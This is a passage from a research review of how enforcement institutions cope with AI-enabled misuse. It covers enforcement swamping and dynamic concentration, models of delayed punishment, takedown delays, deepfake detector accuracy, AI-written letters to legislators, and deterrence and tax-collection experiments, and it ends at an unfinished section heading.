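Kleiman and Kilmer's remedy, which they call dynamic concentration, needs no extra staff. The institution announces whom it will punish first and concentrates on those people until they comply, then moves on to others.

Kleiman's blog post gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each has a one-in-two chance of being punished, for an average penalty of $7.50. That is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. The enforcer then announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al would now be certain to pay $15 if he broke the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and just as certain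 to be punished, so he obeys too, and the enforcer has no one to punish.

The same reasoning works for 100 people. Suppose the institution numbers them and promises to punish the lowest-numbered offenders first. If it can punish 20 people, people 1 to 20 know they cannot escape punishment if they offend, so they comply. That puts people 21 to 40 at the front of the list, so they comply too, and so on up to 100. Under random enforcement, the same capacity would have left all 100 people offending.

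The scheme depends on the targets knowing they are targets. Kleiman suggests that the car park's attendant start at the front and put up a sign, since commuters would take longer to notice an unannounced pattern. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of real programmes, treats direct communication with the targets as a key element. Bluffing is risky because if the authorities fail to carry out a threat, people are less likely to believe the next one. Researchers have also tested concentrated sanctions in laboratory experiments.

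Lando and Shavell (2004), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, argue that focusing enforcement on some groups can be worthwhile even when every group breaks the law equally often. For example, a tax authority might audit one region more than another. An official could find this hard to defend in public, because two people who had done the same thing would face different risks of an audit depending on where they lived.

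Dynamic concentration looks harder to use against people who misuse AI. An institution cannot easily threaten a fraudster abroad who changes accounts every day, and may not know that a new account belongs to someone on its list. It could concentrate on a type of offence instead, for example by promising to pursue every voice-cloning fraud that uses a particular payment service. Offenders might move to another service, although switching would take some effort.

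### When the assumptions fail

The swamping example assumes that all 100 people would offend if they expected to gain from it. Most people have scruples, and in this example 21 people who refuse to offend are enough to deter the rest. Even if the other 79 all offended, each would face an expected penalty of 4 × 20 ÷ 79, slightly more than the gain of 1. Automation could undo this protection. If each of the 79 committed two offences, 20 punishments would have to cover 158 offences, and the expected penalty per offence would drop to about 0.51. However, the model leaves out the fact that arresting one prolific offender can prevent many offences.

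Kleiman describes many offenders as impulsive, short-sighted and badly informed. Such offenders may be slow to notice a change in risk, so a flood of false reports might be over before anyone exploited it. Tyler reports that measured deterrence effects are typically weak. If offenders respond only slightly to risk, overloading the police would attract few new offenders, but announcing targets would not deter many either.

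Two equilibria can also appear in models that track how people move into and out of crime instead of their individual calculations. Every version of the model in *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* has a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium with a threshold between them. In these models, the size of the criminal population depends more on how readily people give up crime than on how many go to prison. The models are abstract and contain no empirical findings, so they cannot show that any real city is near a threshold.

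In Kleiman's car park, an illegally parked car is also easy to find. Suppose the institution can identify an offender only one time in five. The expected penalty is then at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so even a lone offender gains by offending. The good equilibrium disappears, and extra staff or a list of targets can restore it only if they also improve identification. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty attacker but has unreliable evidence of who that is. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards that attacker and away from the others, who then have more reason to attack. Offending can therefore encourage more offending even if the defender has plenty of capacity. For crimes that AI makes hard to trace, poor identification seems a more serious problem than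 a shortage of staff.

Fixed capacity is a reasonable assumption over a few months. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, note that police forces, regulators and tax inspectors depend mainly on employees, whom they cannot recruit at short notice. In their model, which includes moderate and severe offences, more enforcement resources can make crime worse, which complicates the advice to add staff. They also find that punishing moderate offences less than severe ones always helps during a crime wave, because it gives offenders a reason to choose the lesser crime.

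Over several years an institution can expand, so the outcome depends on whether its capacity keeps pace with demand. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proves that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by only a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity with no further expansion delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore favours measures that slow the growth in workload, such as a limit on submissions per person.

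An office close to its limit might do better to expand before trying to slow the growth in cases. An office that can handle 100 cases a day and receives 80, with arrivals growing by 30% a year, will overload in about ten months. Halving the growth rate postpones that to about 19 months, while doubling capacity postpones it to three and a half years. Stopping growth would prevent the overload, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and limits may not deter people acting in bad faith. Naito's calculation is theoretical too, and no workload can grow by 30% a year forever.

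*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) applies the swamping theory to cigarette smuggling. It concludes that when smuggling becomes more profitable, extra enforcement has more effect before the illegal market has grown than afterwards. The swamping arithmetic supports this conclusion, since an institution needs a capacity of 16 to make crime unprofitable for 60 offenders but 26 for 100. Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman's funding came through a contract with the tobacco company Altria, which has an interest in how governments police smuggling, although they state that it had no role in the writing.

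None of the models so far gives the institution any AI of its own. If AI doubled the number of cases that staff could handle properly, a capacity of 20 would become 40 and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Bartolucci and Vivo explain why the gain may be smaller. A person has to review what the AI produces, and some errors slip through and create more work later. AI relieves an overloaded queue only if

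review time + expected time spent on later corrections < time to do the case by hand.

In one illustration, a case takes one staff hour to process by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of cases come back for long corrections, so the average is 0.85 hours. An office with 100 staff hours a day that receives 110 cases a day can stabilise its queue by sending at least 61% of them through the AI. At 120 cases a day, the work would take 102 hours even if every case went through the AI, so the backlog would keep growing.

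Overload also affects how carefully people check the AI's work. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when every minute of review delays other cases, a rational reviewer examines only the riskier outputs and spends less time on each. A flood of false reports could therefore cause more mistakes in genuine cases as well as longer waits. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already introduced AI in response to a quarter of the surges in their dataset, though most of the tools handle only one step of the process.

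## Models of responses that come too late

An institution with enough staff for every case can still fail by acting too late. The damage from a delay depends on how the harm grows in the meantime.

### How harm grows during a delay

A one-off harm, such as a bomb, is over before anyone can respond. A quick response may save some of the injured or prevent a second attack, but it cannot make the first explosion smaller. A constant harm, such as a steady run of frauds, grows in proportion to the delay. A self-spreading harm, such as a computer worm or an infectious disease, grows exponentially at first, because each case causes more cases:

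harm = initial harm × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

If the harm doubles every three days, it doubles three more times in nine extra days and becomes eight times as large.

| Harm | Victims if the response comes on day 3 | Victims if it comes on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, 10 victims | 10 | 10 |
| Constant, 10 victims a day | 30 | 120 |
| Self-spreading, 10 victims at the start | 20 | 160 |

If automation cut the doubling time to a day and a half, the same nine days would multiply the harm by 64.

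A self-spreading harm can also start to grow faster than people can contain it. Suppose a worm starts on 10 computers and doubles every three days, which is about 26% a day, and a security team can clean 100 computers a day. The team can shrink the outbreak only while fewer than about 385 computers are infected, because above that number the worm infects more than 100 new ones a day. It passes 385 after just under 16 days, so the team would succeed if it started on day 14 but fail if it started on day 18. A short delay can therefore turn a containable harm into a much larger one, but only if each case leads to more cases. Ordinary fraud doesn't spread this way unless fraudsters use each victim's account to reach the next victim.

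Exponential growth eventually stops, because a worm runs out of computers to infect and a video runs out of new viewers. After that, delay does little more harm because most of the damage has already happened. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, estimated when this happens to illegal posts. They used a year of takedown records from an EU database to simulate how posts would spread among about 10,000 accounts if platforms removed them at different speeds. With an average delay under nine hours, removal cut both the amount of illegal content in circulation and its audience by roughly 95% or more. With an average delay of a day, it cut the audience by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to the amount in circulation.

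The one-day result is partly due to the simulation removing posts at random, so that with an average delay of one day, about 37% of posts are still online after a day.

The real average delays were 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, so the YouTube figure is poor evidence about more dangerous content. On TikTok, the average was one day for child endangerment and 54 days for fraud. Truong and colleagues assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If people share illegal posts more eagerly, delay does more damage than it did in the simulation.

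### Punishment based on old information

In these calculations, offenders never react to the institution. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population that does react, and asks whether delayed punishment alone can destabilise it. The central equation is

x′(t) = x(t) × (1 − x(t)) × [a − C × p(x(t − D))].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
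|---|---|---|
| x(t) | Share of the population offending at time t | Varies |
| x′(t) | Rate at which that share is changing | Varies |
| a | Gain from offending instead of complying, before any punishment | 1 |
| C | Cost of a punishment to the offender | 2 |
| D | Delay before the institution responds to people's behaviour | Varies |
| p | Chance of punishment, given the share who were offending D earlier | Between 0 and 1 |

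The term in square brackets is the gain from offending minus the expected punishment. Offending spreads when this term is positive and declines when it is negative. Because of the factor x(1 − x), the level of offending changes fastest when the population is evenly split and stops changing when everyone or no one offends. Itkin calls the punished behaviour "radical", and it need not be a crime.

The chance of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

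p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (x − threshold))).

The institution tolerates a little offending and becomes much more likely to punish as offending passes the threshold. The sharpness, k, sets how abrupt the change is. With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.3, the chance of punishment is 27% when a fifth of the population offends, 50% at the threshold and 73% when two fifths offend.

Offending settles where the gain equals the expected punishment. Itkin writes this equilibrium share as x*, and it satisfies

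p(x*) = a ÷ C.

In the example, a ÷ C is a half, so x* is 0.3. If the institution reacts at once, this level is stable, because any rise in offending makes punishment more likely, which brings offending back down.

Delay weakens this correction. Suppose offending has risen from 20% to 40%, but the institution is still acting on the 20% figure. The expected punishment is 2 × 0.27 = 0.54, below the gain of 1, so offending keeps rising. An up-to-date institution would have imposed an expected punishment of 1.46 and reversed the rise. The delayed institution punishes heavily only later and continues after many people have stopped, which pushes offending below 30%. It is then also too late in relaxing the punishment.

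To find out how long a delay the equilibrium can withstand, Itkin looks at small gaps between current offending and x*. A gap u changes according to

u′(t) = −b × u(t − D), where b = C × x*(1 − x*) × p′(x*).

Here p′(x*) is the slope of the S-curve at the equilibrium, and b measures how strongly the system corrects a gap. If the delay is short, the gap closes. When b × D reaches π ÷ 2, the correction comes a quarter of a cycle late, and the gap swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. That gives the critical delay, beyond which a stable level of offending becomes unstable:

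critical delay = π ÷ (2 × C × x*(1 − x*) × p′(x*)).

In the example, the slope is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so b is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.05. The critical delay is therefore 3.14 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.5 time units. Doubling k to 20 doubles the slope and halves the critical delay to about 0.75. An institution that responds more sharply tolerates less delay because it overreacts more to an outdated figure. Itkin also proves that, just past the critical delay, the swings start small and grow as the delay increases.

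The length of a time unit in this model depends on how quickly people change their behaviour when offending becomes more or less profitable. If they changed twice as fast, the critical delay would be half as long in calendar time. This suggests that AI misuse could make an unchanged delay too long, though Itkin does not discuss the possibility. For example, automated fraudsters might return to a market within hours of enforcement easing, where human gangs would have taken weeks.

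Making offending more profitable has a less obvious effect. Itkin writes that a larger gain shortens the critical delay, but the formula does not always give that result. With the other values unchanged:

| Gain from offending (a) | Equilibrium share offending | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 1.7 |

AI misuse that made crime more rewarding would raise the usual level of offending throughout this range, but would not necessarily make that level less stable.

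### The simulation with 240 agents

Itkin then tested the mechanism on 240 simulated agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. More radical behaviour paid better but cost more if the institution punished it, and the chance of punishment depended on how radical the population had been some steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

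- Fixed-policy agents chose at random, with odds that never changed.
- Reactive agents became more radical as soon as enforcement looked low, and had no memory of past punishment.
- Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each behaviour had paid in each situation.

The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
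|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents were stable in every run without a delay and in 90% of runs with a delay of two steps. With a delay of three steps, 62% of their runs were runaway. Delays did not affect fixed-policy agents, because they ignored enforcement. Delays affected learning agents less than reactive agents, because learning agents remembered past punishment and were slower to exploit a lull in enforcement. But even without a delay, only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable.

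A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents rises above 40% at any point in its second half. Even in those runs, the average share over that half never exceeded 30%, so the term describes large but bounded swings rather than a takeover by radicals. The runaway rate also depends on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it is 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%, but reactive agents remain the most fragile and fixed-policy agents the least.

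Itkin recommends shorter delays and more gradual responses. In runs with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, raising the sharpness of the response from 3 to 40 increased the runaway rate from 16% to 64%. Giving the institution its own learning system, which used the same delayed information, seemed to help less. The runaway rate fell from 32% to 20%, but with 50 runs per condition that could be chance.

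It is unclear which agents people who misuse AI would resemble. Software that automatically targets whichever bank is blocking the fewest payments today would be close to a reactive agent. A gang that remembers which accounts it lost last year would behave more like the learning agents. Most people may be closer to the fixed-policy agents, because they would not commit fraud however weak enforcement became.

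### When delay is harmless

Itkin built the model to show that delay can cause instability even without malicious actors. It does not include AI misuse, and Itkin did not fit it to data from any real institution. Itkin also chose settings in which the theory predicted instability. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can work in a more complicated population, but not that it operates in any police force or court.

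In related models, the effect of delay depends on where it occurs. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, by Alboszta and Miękisz, studies a population with a stable mix of two strategies. If people copy each other based on old payoffs, a long delay makes the mix oscillate, much as in Itkin's model. If the delay is the time new players take to mature, the mix stays stable however long the delay is. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation* (Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) finds situations in which delay can start a cycle only if some players switch strategy at random.

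Cycles can have causes other than slow responses. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), the strength of enforcement changes with the number of people who cooperate, and this feedback can produce repeated waves of cooperation and enforcement. So waves in real crime figures would not prove that slow responses had caused them.

A more serious limitation for overloaded institutions is that in Itkin's model, the chance of punishment rises as more people offend, whereas under enforcement swamping it falls. The slope p′(x*) is then negative, and the equilibrium is unstable even without delay. It becomes a tipping point, like the one at 80 offenders in the swamping example. Itkin's result applies to an institution that can still increase enforcement when it notices a problem.

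Slow institutions may also punish the wrong people. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), a companion paper, finds that delay and classification errors do not interact in its simulations. As long as the system stays stable, delay does not change the average chance of punishment, so speeding up the institution will not correct its errors. Delay and error may be harder to separate in real institutions, because checking evidence more carefully usually takes time.

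### Johnson's forecast of daily attacks

The time between attacks matters as well as the time taken to respond. An institution that takes a week to respond to each attack is handling about one at a time if attacks come weekly, and about seven if they come daily. *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2024) predicted that AI-assisted attacks across social media would occur almost daily by mid-2024.

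Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, and his colleagues mapped linked online communities with more than a billion members in total. They labelled a community a bad actor if at least two of its 20 latest posts contained hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism, so the label covers many people who have committed no crime. The forecast comes from a separate "progress curve", which describes how the gaps between successive attacks shrink as attackers improve:

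gap after attack n = first gap × n^(−β).

A larger β means faster improvement. Reliable data on AI attacks did not exist, so Johnson and colleagues borrowed values from automated attacks on financial markets and cyberattacks on US infrastructure. They set the first gap at about 100 days, roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar systems.

They call these estimates "obviously crude", and the result is very sensitive to β. If β is 1, the gap shrinks to one day at the hundredth attack, about 17 months after the count begins. If β is 2, it shrinks to one day at the tenth attack, after about five months. The paper gives the logarithm of β as about 2. Its figure for the first gap implies a base 10 logarithm, which would make β equal to 100, and attacks would become practically continuous after the first gap. The curve also gives a calendar date only if someone decides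 when to start counting. A preprint, *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (2023), used the same two estimates and predicted early 2024.

Later data support the direction of the forecast better than its date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two counts of AI incidents:

- The AI Incident Database, which human editors check, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It therefore reached about one a day a year later than Johnson and colleagues predicted.
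- The OECD's automated monitor of news reports found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, or about 14 a day.

Both counts include accidents and system failures as well as misuse. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious users had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other type, while reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. An editor of the AI Incident Database told Booth that part of the overall rise reflects closer media attention, and that news reports capture only a fraction of real harms.

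The forecast of daily attacks by mid-2024 does not define an attack precisely enough for anyone to count them, so the available data can neither confirm nor refute it. Someone was almost certainly misusing AI every day by then, but that is a weaker claim. Johnson and colleagues also made a more specific prediction, that bad actors would prefer basic tools such as GPT-2, partly because newer models filtered their output and were not freely available. This prediction has held up poorly. Booth's examples of misuse include a large cyberattack that used Anthropic's Claude Code and sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok.

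Johnson and colleagues also model how an agency could respond, measuring each side's strength by its number of communities. A stronger agency can usually contain the bad actors by breaking the links between their communities, but very large clusters can keep reappearing until the agency is about 2.4 times as strong as the bad actors. Removing every bad-actor community is harder, and a stronger agency can take longer to do it because it leaves smaller clusters that are harder to find. Against 100 such communities, their formula gives about 211 time steps for an agency of strength 110 and 396 for one of strength 200. An institution judged only by how long it takes to remove every community could therefore look slower while containing the problem better.

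A later model by Johnson and others complicates the advice to remove communities. Reducing the number of extremist communities may slow the spread of hate at first, but some kinds of moderation eventually allow it to spread again, according to George Washington University's *GW Study Shows Why Online Hate Crackdowns Can Backfire* (2026). A short evaluation could end before hate starts spreading again.

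### What an institution would have to measure

To apply any of these models, an institution would need to know when each harm began, when someone noticed it and when someone first acted effectively. Truong and colleagues knew when users published posts and when platforms removed them, but not when the platforms learned of them. Most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after notification, so much of the delay probably occurs before anyone reports the post. A legal deadline that starts at notification would not shorten that earlier delay. Truong and colleagues want platforms to publish the detection or notification time as well.

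A single average delay would not be enough to apply Itkin's formula. Prosecutors' charging decisions take a median of two days but a mean of 43, and the two figures would give very different answers. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) extends this kind of model to delays that vary, but using it would require the full distribution of delays.

For a self-spreading harm, someone would also have to estimate the doubling time before the response slowed the spread, when the estimate is most useful but there are the fewest cases to base it on. Reports could also rise because detection had improved.

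To apply Itkin's model, a fraud unit would need to estimate how the chance of punishment changes with the amount of offending. It could compare the share of reports that led to a frozen account in busy and quiet months. If the share fell in busy months, the swamping model would fit better than Itkin's. The unit would also need to know how quickly offenders react to a change in enforcement. It could count attempted frauds each day before and after a sudden change with a known date, such as a bank's new payment check.

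None of this would show how much of the delay AI misuse caused. For that, investigators would have to record which cases involved AI, including those in which the victim never noticed, and compare their delays with those in similar cases without AI.

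## Experiments on false evidence, AI-written messages and sanctions

Most experiments relevant to AI misuse and institutions test a single judgement, such as whether a voter accepts a denial or whether a legislator answers an email. Any effect on how long institutions take to respond usually has to be inferred from the results.

### Denying a true scandal

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. They ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In the main experiments, some participants then read a researcher-written statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed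 how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The other participants saw no response. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The lie raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. The increase was 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment, depending on the version, and 0.21 to 0.24 in an exact repeat 21 months later. Political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the lie.

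People who had watched the scandal on video were harder to fool. In three of the four tests, denying the video did not significantly raise support for the politician. In the fourth, part of the 2022 repeat, a denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That repeat took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Participants were also more familiar with deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings) by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. If familiarity explains the exception, video probably offers less protection now, but the data cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politician called the video a deepfake but said only that the written story was false, and the second claim may be easier to believe.

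AI may contribute little to this dividend. Politicians could call a newspaper story fake long before deepfakes existed, and Schiff and colleagues found only that alleging misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial. Participants' belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, so some may have backed a politician they thought guilty. Such support would do little to help a suspect if a detective had phone records and bank statements. It could still slow an investigation, for instance by reducing the pressure on a politician to cooperate, but the experiments did not test this.

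### Detectors on real-world deepfakes

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, deepfake detectors do about 50% worse on real-world material than on benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare them. The figure matches a result in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested freely available detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on a free checking service called TrueMedia.org. It then compared the results with the same detectors' scores on older test sets.

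The measure that fell by half, the AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the results of the three main detectors that Chandra and colleagues list for each medium. Its last column shows how much of the detectors' advantage over guessing disappeared.

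| Medium | AUC on older tests | AUC on 2024 material | Fall in AUC | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 89% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 97% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 92% |

The paper's headline figure for video is a 50% fall in AUC, but its results for individual detectors imply a 41% fall. Both percentages make the detectors sound better than they were, because a detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1 to 0.5, does no better than chance.

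The result applies to free detectors used without further training. Commercial products did much better, and the best of them correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The audio score is probably too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. The test material was also unusual because people tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves, which made the test harder. However, the researchers dropped items they could not label, which made it easier.

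Later results for images are mixed. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that adjusting the settings of one of the free approaches raised its accuracy on the same benchmark from 63% to 81%, almost level with the best commercial product. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 high-quality fake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tried had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary image compression made some detectors much worse. Websites and messaging apps routinely compress images, so an image could become harder to check even if nobody tried to disguise it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a set of images that deceive people and also push the performance of leading detectors towards chance.

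*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the 2024 figure of a 45% to 50% fall. That figure is reasonable as a general warning about untested detectors, but it is out of date as an estimate of how well a police laboratory's software works today, since both the fakes and the detectors have changed.

Even a good detector can add to investigators' work. The best commercial image detector in the 2024 test missed 29% of fakes but, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged only about 1% of genuine images. If investigators ran it on 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, it would flag 71 fakes and roughly 100 genuine images. Someone would have to check about 170 images by hand, and 29 fakes would go unnoticed.

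Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would be at least 90% accurate. They infer this from how often their labellers agreed with each other, which is weaker evidence than a test against known answers. The labellers also drew on outside information, searching for the original source, reading fact-checkers' articles and comparing clips with full-length recordings. This works for a politician's speech, but a detective with a recording of a private conversation has no public original to compare it with.

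Untrained people probably do worse. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2023 study in several countries to support the claim that people can no longer tell AI-generated media from real media. None of these detector tests had jurors or detectives weigh a clip alongside other evidence, and the forensic problems in abuse cases may differ from those in a benchmark.

### AI-written letters to officials

Two early experiments tested whether officials would treat machine-written text as the work of real citizens. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss fooled Idaho officials with comments written by GPT-2, a weak model compared with those available a year later.

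In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a larger experiment with a comparison group, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message, so they compared reply rates.

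Overall, response rates differed by only 2%. They were almost identical on gun control and health policy. On education, GPT-3's messages got slightly more replies, though this could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators answered GPT-3's messages less often, but only by about 4%.

Kreps and Kriner worried mainly that fake letters would mislead legislators about public opinion. Their result also suggests that an AI-written email takes up about as much of an office's time as a real one, because staff do not filter it out before replying. The experiment could not show whether such emails slow an office down, because each legislator received only four or five messages, far too few to create a queue.

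Some recipients did notice mistakes. One email began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Others switched sides in the gun debate partway through, and many lacked any detail about the legislator's district. Kreps and Kriner thought that the need for a person to catch such errors would limit automated abuse, but they expected the errors to become rarer as models improved, which has happened. Current models seldom contradict themselves in a short letter, and an AI agent can look up a district's schools and roads before it writes. Senders therefore no longer need a human checker, which used to limit how many emails they could send.

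Officials have also changed since 2020, when few legislative staff had any reason to suspect that a polite letter came from a machine. Repeating the experiment today might produce lower reply rates for AI-written and human letters alike, because staff might distrust both. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) set out to study such indirect effects, including whether knowing that AI may have drafted a message changes how people think about political participation. If suspicion makes officials ignore genuine letters, an antisocial actor could harm honest correspondents while sending little mail.

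Automatic filters would not fully solve this. Kreps and Kriner mention tools that recognised machine-generated text with close to 90% accuracy. If such a tool misclassified human and machine-generated text equally often, an office using it would wrongly discard about 100 of every 1,000 genuine letters. The experiments also used messages written to persuade, so their results may not apply to false crime reports, which would face different checks. Consultation records and complaint statistics are better evidence of how much AI-written text now reaches institutions.

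### How people respond to fines and checks

Slower or weaker enforcement matters more if it tempts other people to offend. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (Agranov and Buyalskaya, 2021), later published in *Management Science*, tested how the wording of a threat affects lying. A computer dealt each of 424 students at the University of California, San Diego a card numbered from 1 to 5, and paid them $2 times the number they reported. The students had to decide in advance what to report for each possible card. In most versions, the computer checked 20% of reports and fined liars.

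Lying paid, even with the checks. A liar who reported a 5 earned $10 and faced a one-in-five chance of a fine averaging $5, so the expected payoff was

10 − 0.2 × 5 = $9.

A student who honestly reported a 4 earned just $8. Anyone who cared only about average earnings would have reported a 5 every time. Without checks, 64% of students did so. With checks, a third or fewer did, although lying still earned more on average.

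Checks also seemed to make some honest students less honest. Without checks, 23% reported every card truthfully, but only 3% did when they faced checks and a fixed $5 fine. Agranov and Buyalskaya connect this to earlier research in which outside incentives weakened people's own motivation to behave well. The groups had only about 80 students each, so the percentages are uncertain. If the effect is real, an institution that starts to treat everyone as a suspect could lose some of the voluntary honesty that keeps its caseload manageable.

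The most effective threat was a vague one, a fine of "at least $3" that was in fact either $3 or $7 with equal chance. Compared with students who knew that the fine was exactly $5, students who heard this threat were 21 percentage points less likely to lie about a 2 and 31 points less likely to lie about a 3. In a follow-up with 190 new students, those who heard "at least $3" expected to pay $5.30 themselves, while those who heard "at most $7" expected $4.60, but the two groups did not lie at significantly different rates. The study supports the view that perceived punishment matters. Because the chance of a check stayed at 20% and liars were fined at once, it provides little evidence about delay or overload.

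Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, came closer to testing an overloaded enforcer like the one in the swamping model. They recruited 800 people online to play a tax game in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points and could settle for 80, an amount that rose to 92 over 30 seconds. A player who refused paid nothing unless the enforcer audited them, in which case they paid the full 100. The enforcer could audit only two players per group, and in every group two players could not settle.

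When the enforcer chose whom to audit at random, a player who refused to settle faced at most a two-in-three chance of an audit, because the two players who could not settle were always among the possible targets. Refusing therefore carried an expected loss of at most 67 points, compared with at least 80 for settling. Even so, 48% of the players who could settle did so.

Most groups also ended up somewhere between nearly everyone paying and nearly nobody paying, whereas they might have split between those extremes if each had settled into one equilibrium or the other. Both experiments suggest that many people comply even when a strict calculation favours offending, perhaps from caution or a dislike of cheating. A real institution may therefore tip into mass offending less easily than the model implies, at least while people rather than software make the decisions.

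Announcing the order of audits helped. When players knew the order, 54% settled, and when they could also see their own place in the queue move up as others paid, 67% did. The theory had predicted close to 100%. Many players apparently did not work out that the people ahead of them would pay and leave them next in line for an audit, and the live information made this easier to work out.

### Announced deadlines for taxpayers in Lima

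The same three economists then tested the idea in a trial with 13,432 people who had fallen behind on property taxes in Jesús María, a district of Lima (*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024). The district's tax office could seize money from roughly 400 debtors a month, because each seizure needed legal work and a bank's cooperation.

For half of the debtors in the trial, the office followed its usual procedure. It told them all at once that they were late, sent most of them a legal notice, waited about three months and then pursued mainly those who owed most. It ranked the other debtors, partly by how likely each was to pay. The top 400 had a firm deadline, six weeks away on average, after which the office would seize the money. The office told the next 400 that it would seize their money within 12 weeks. The rest received a reminder and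 a warning that they might move up the ranking. Whenever someone paid, another debtor took their place.

The office made 533 seizures under the new system and 531 under the old one. Over five months, it collected 9.2% more from the debtors on the ranked list, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few very large payments. The municipality estimated that the new system took 40% of the staff time spent on collection in the trial, and the old one 60%.

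This is good evidence that an overstretched office can do better without more staff. The gain was modest, though, and it depended on the office knowing every debtor's name and what each one owed. Police don't have that kind of information about anonymous fraudsters.

### Swift punishment in Hawaii and elsewhere

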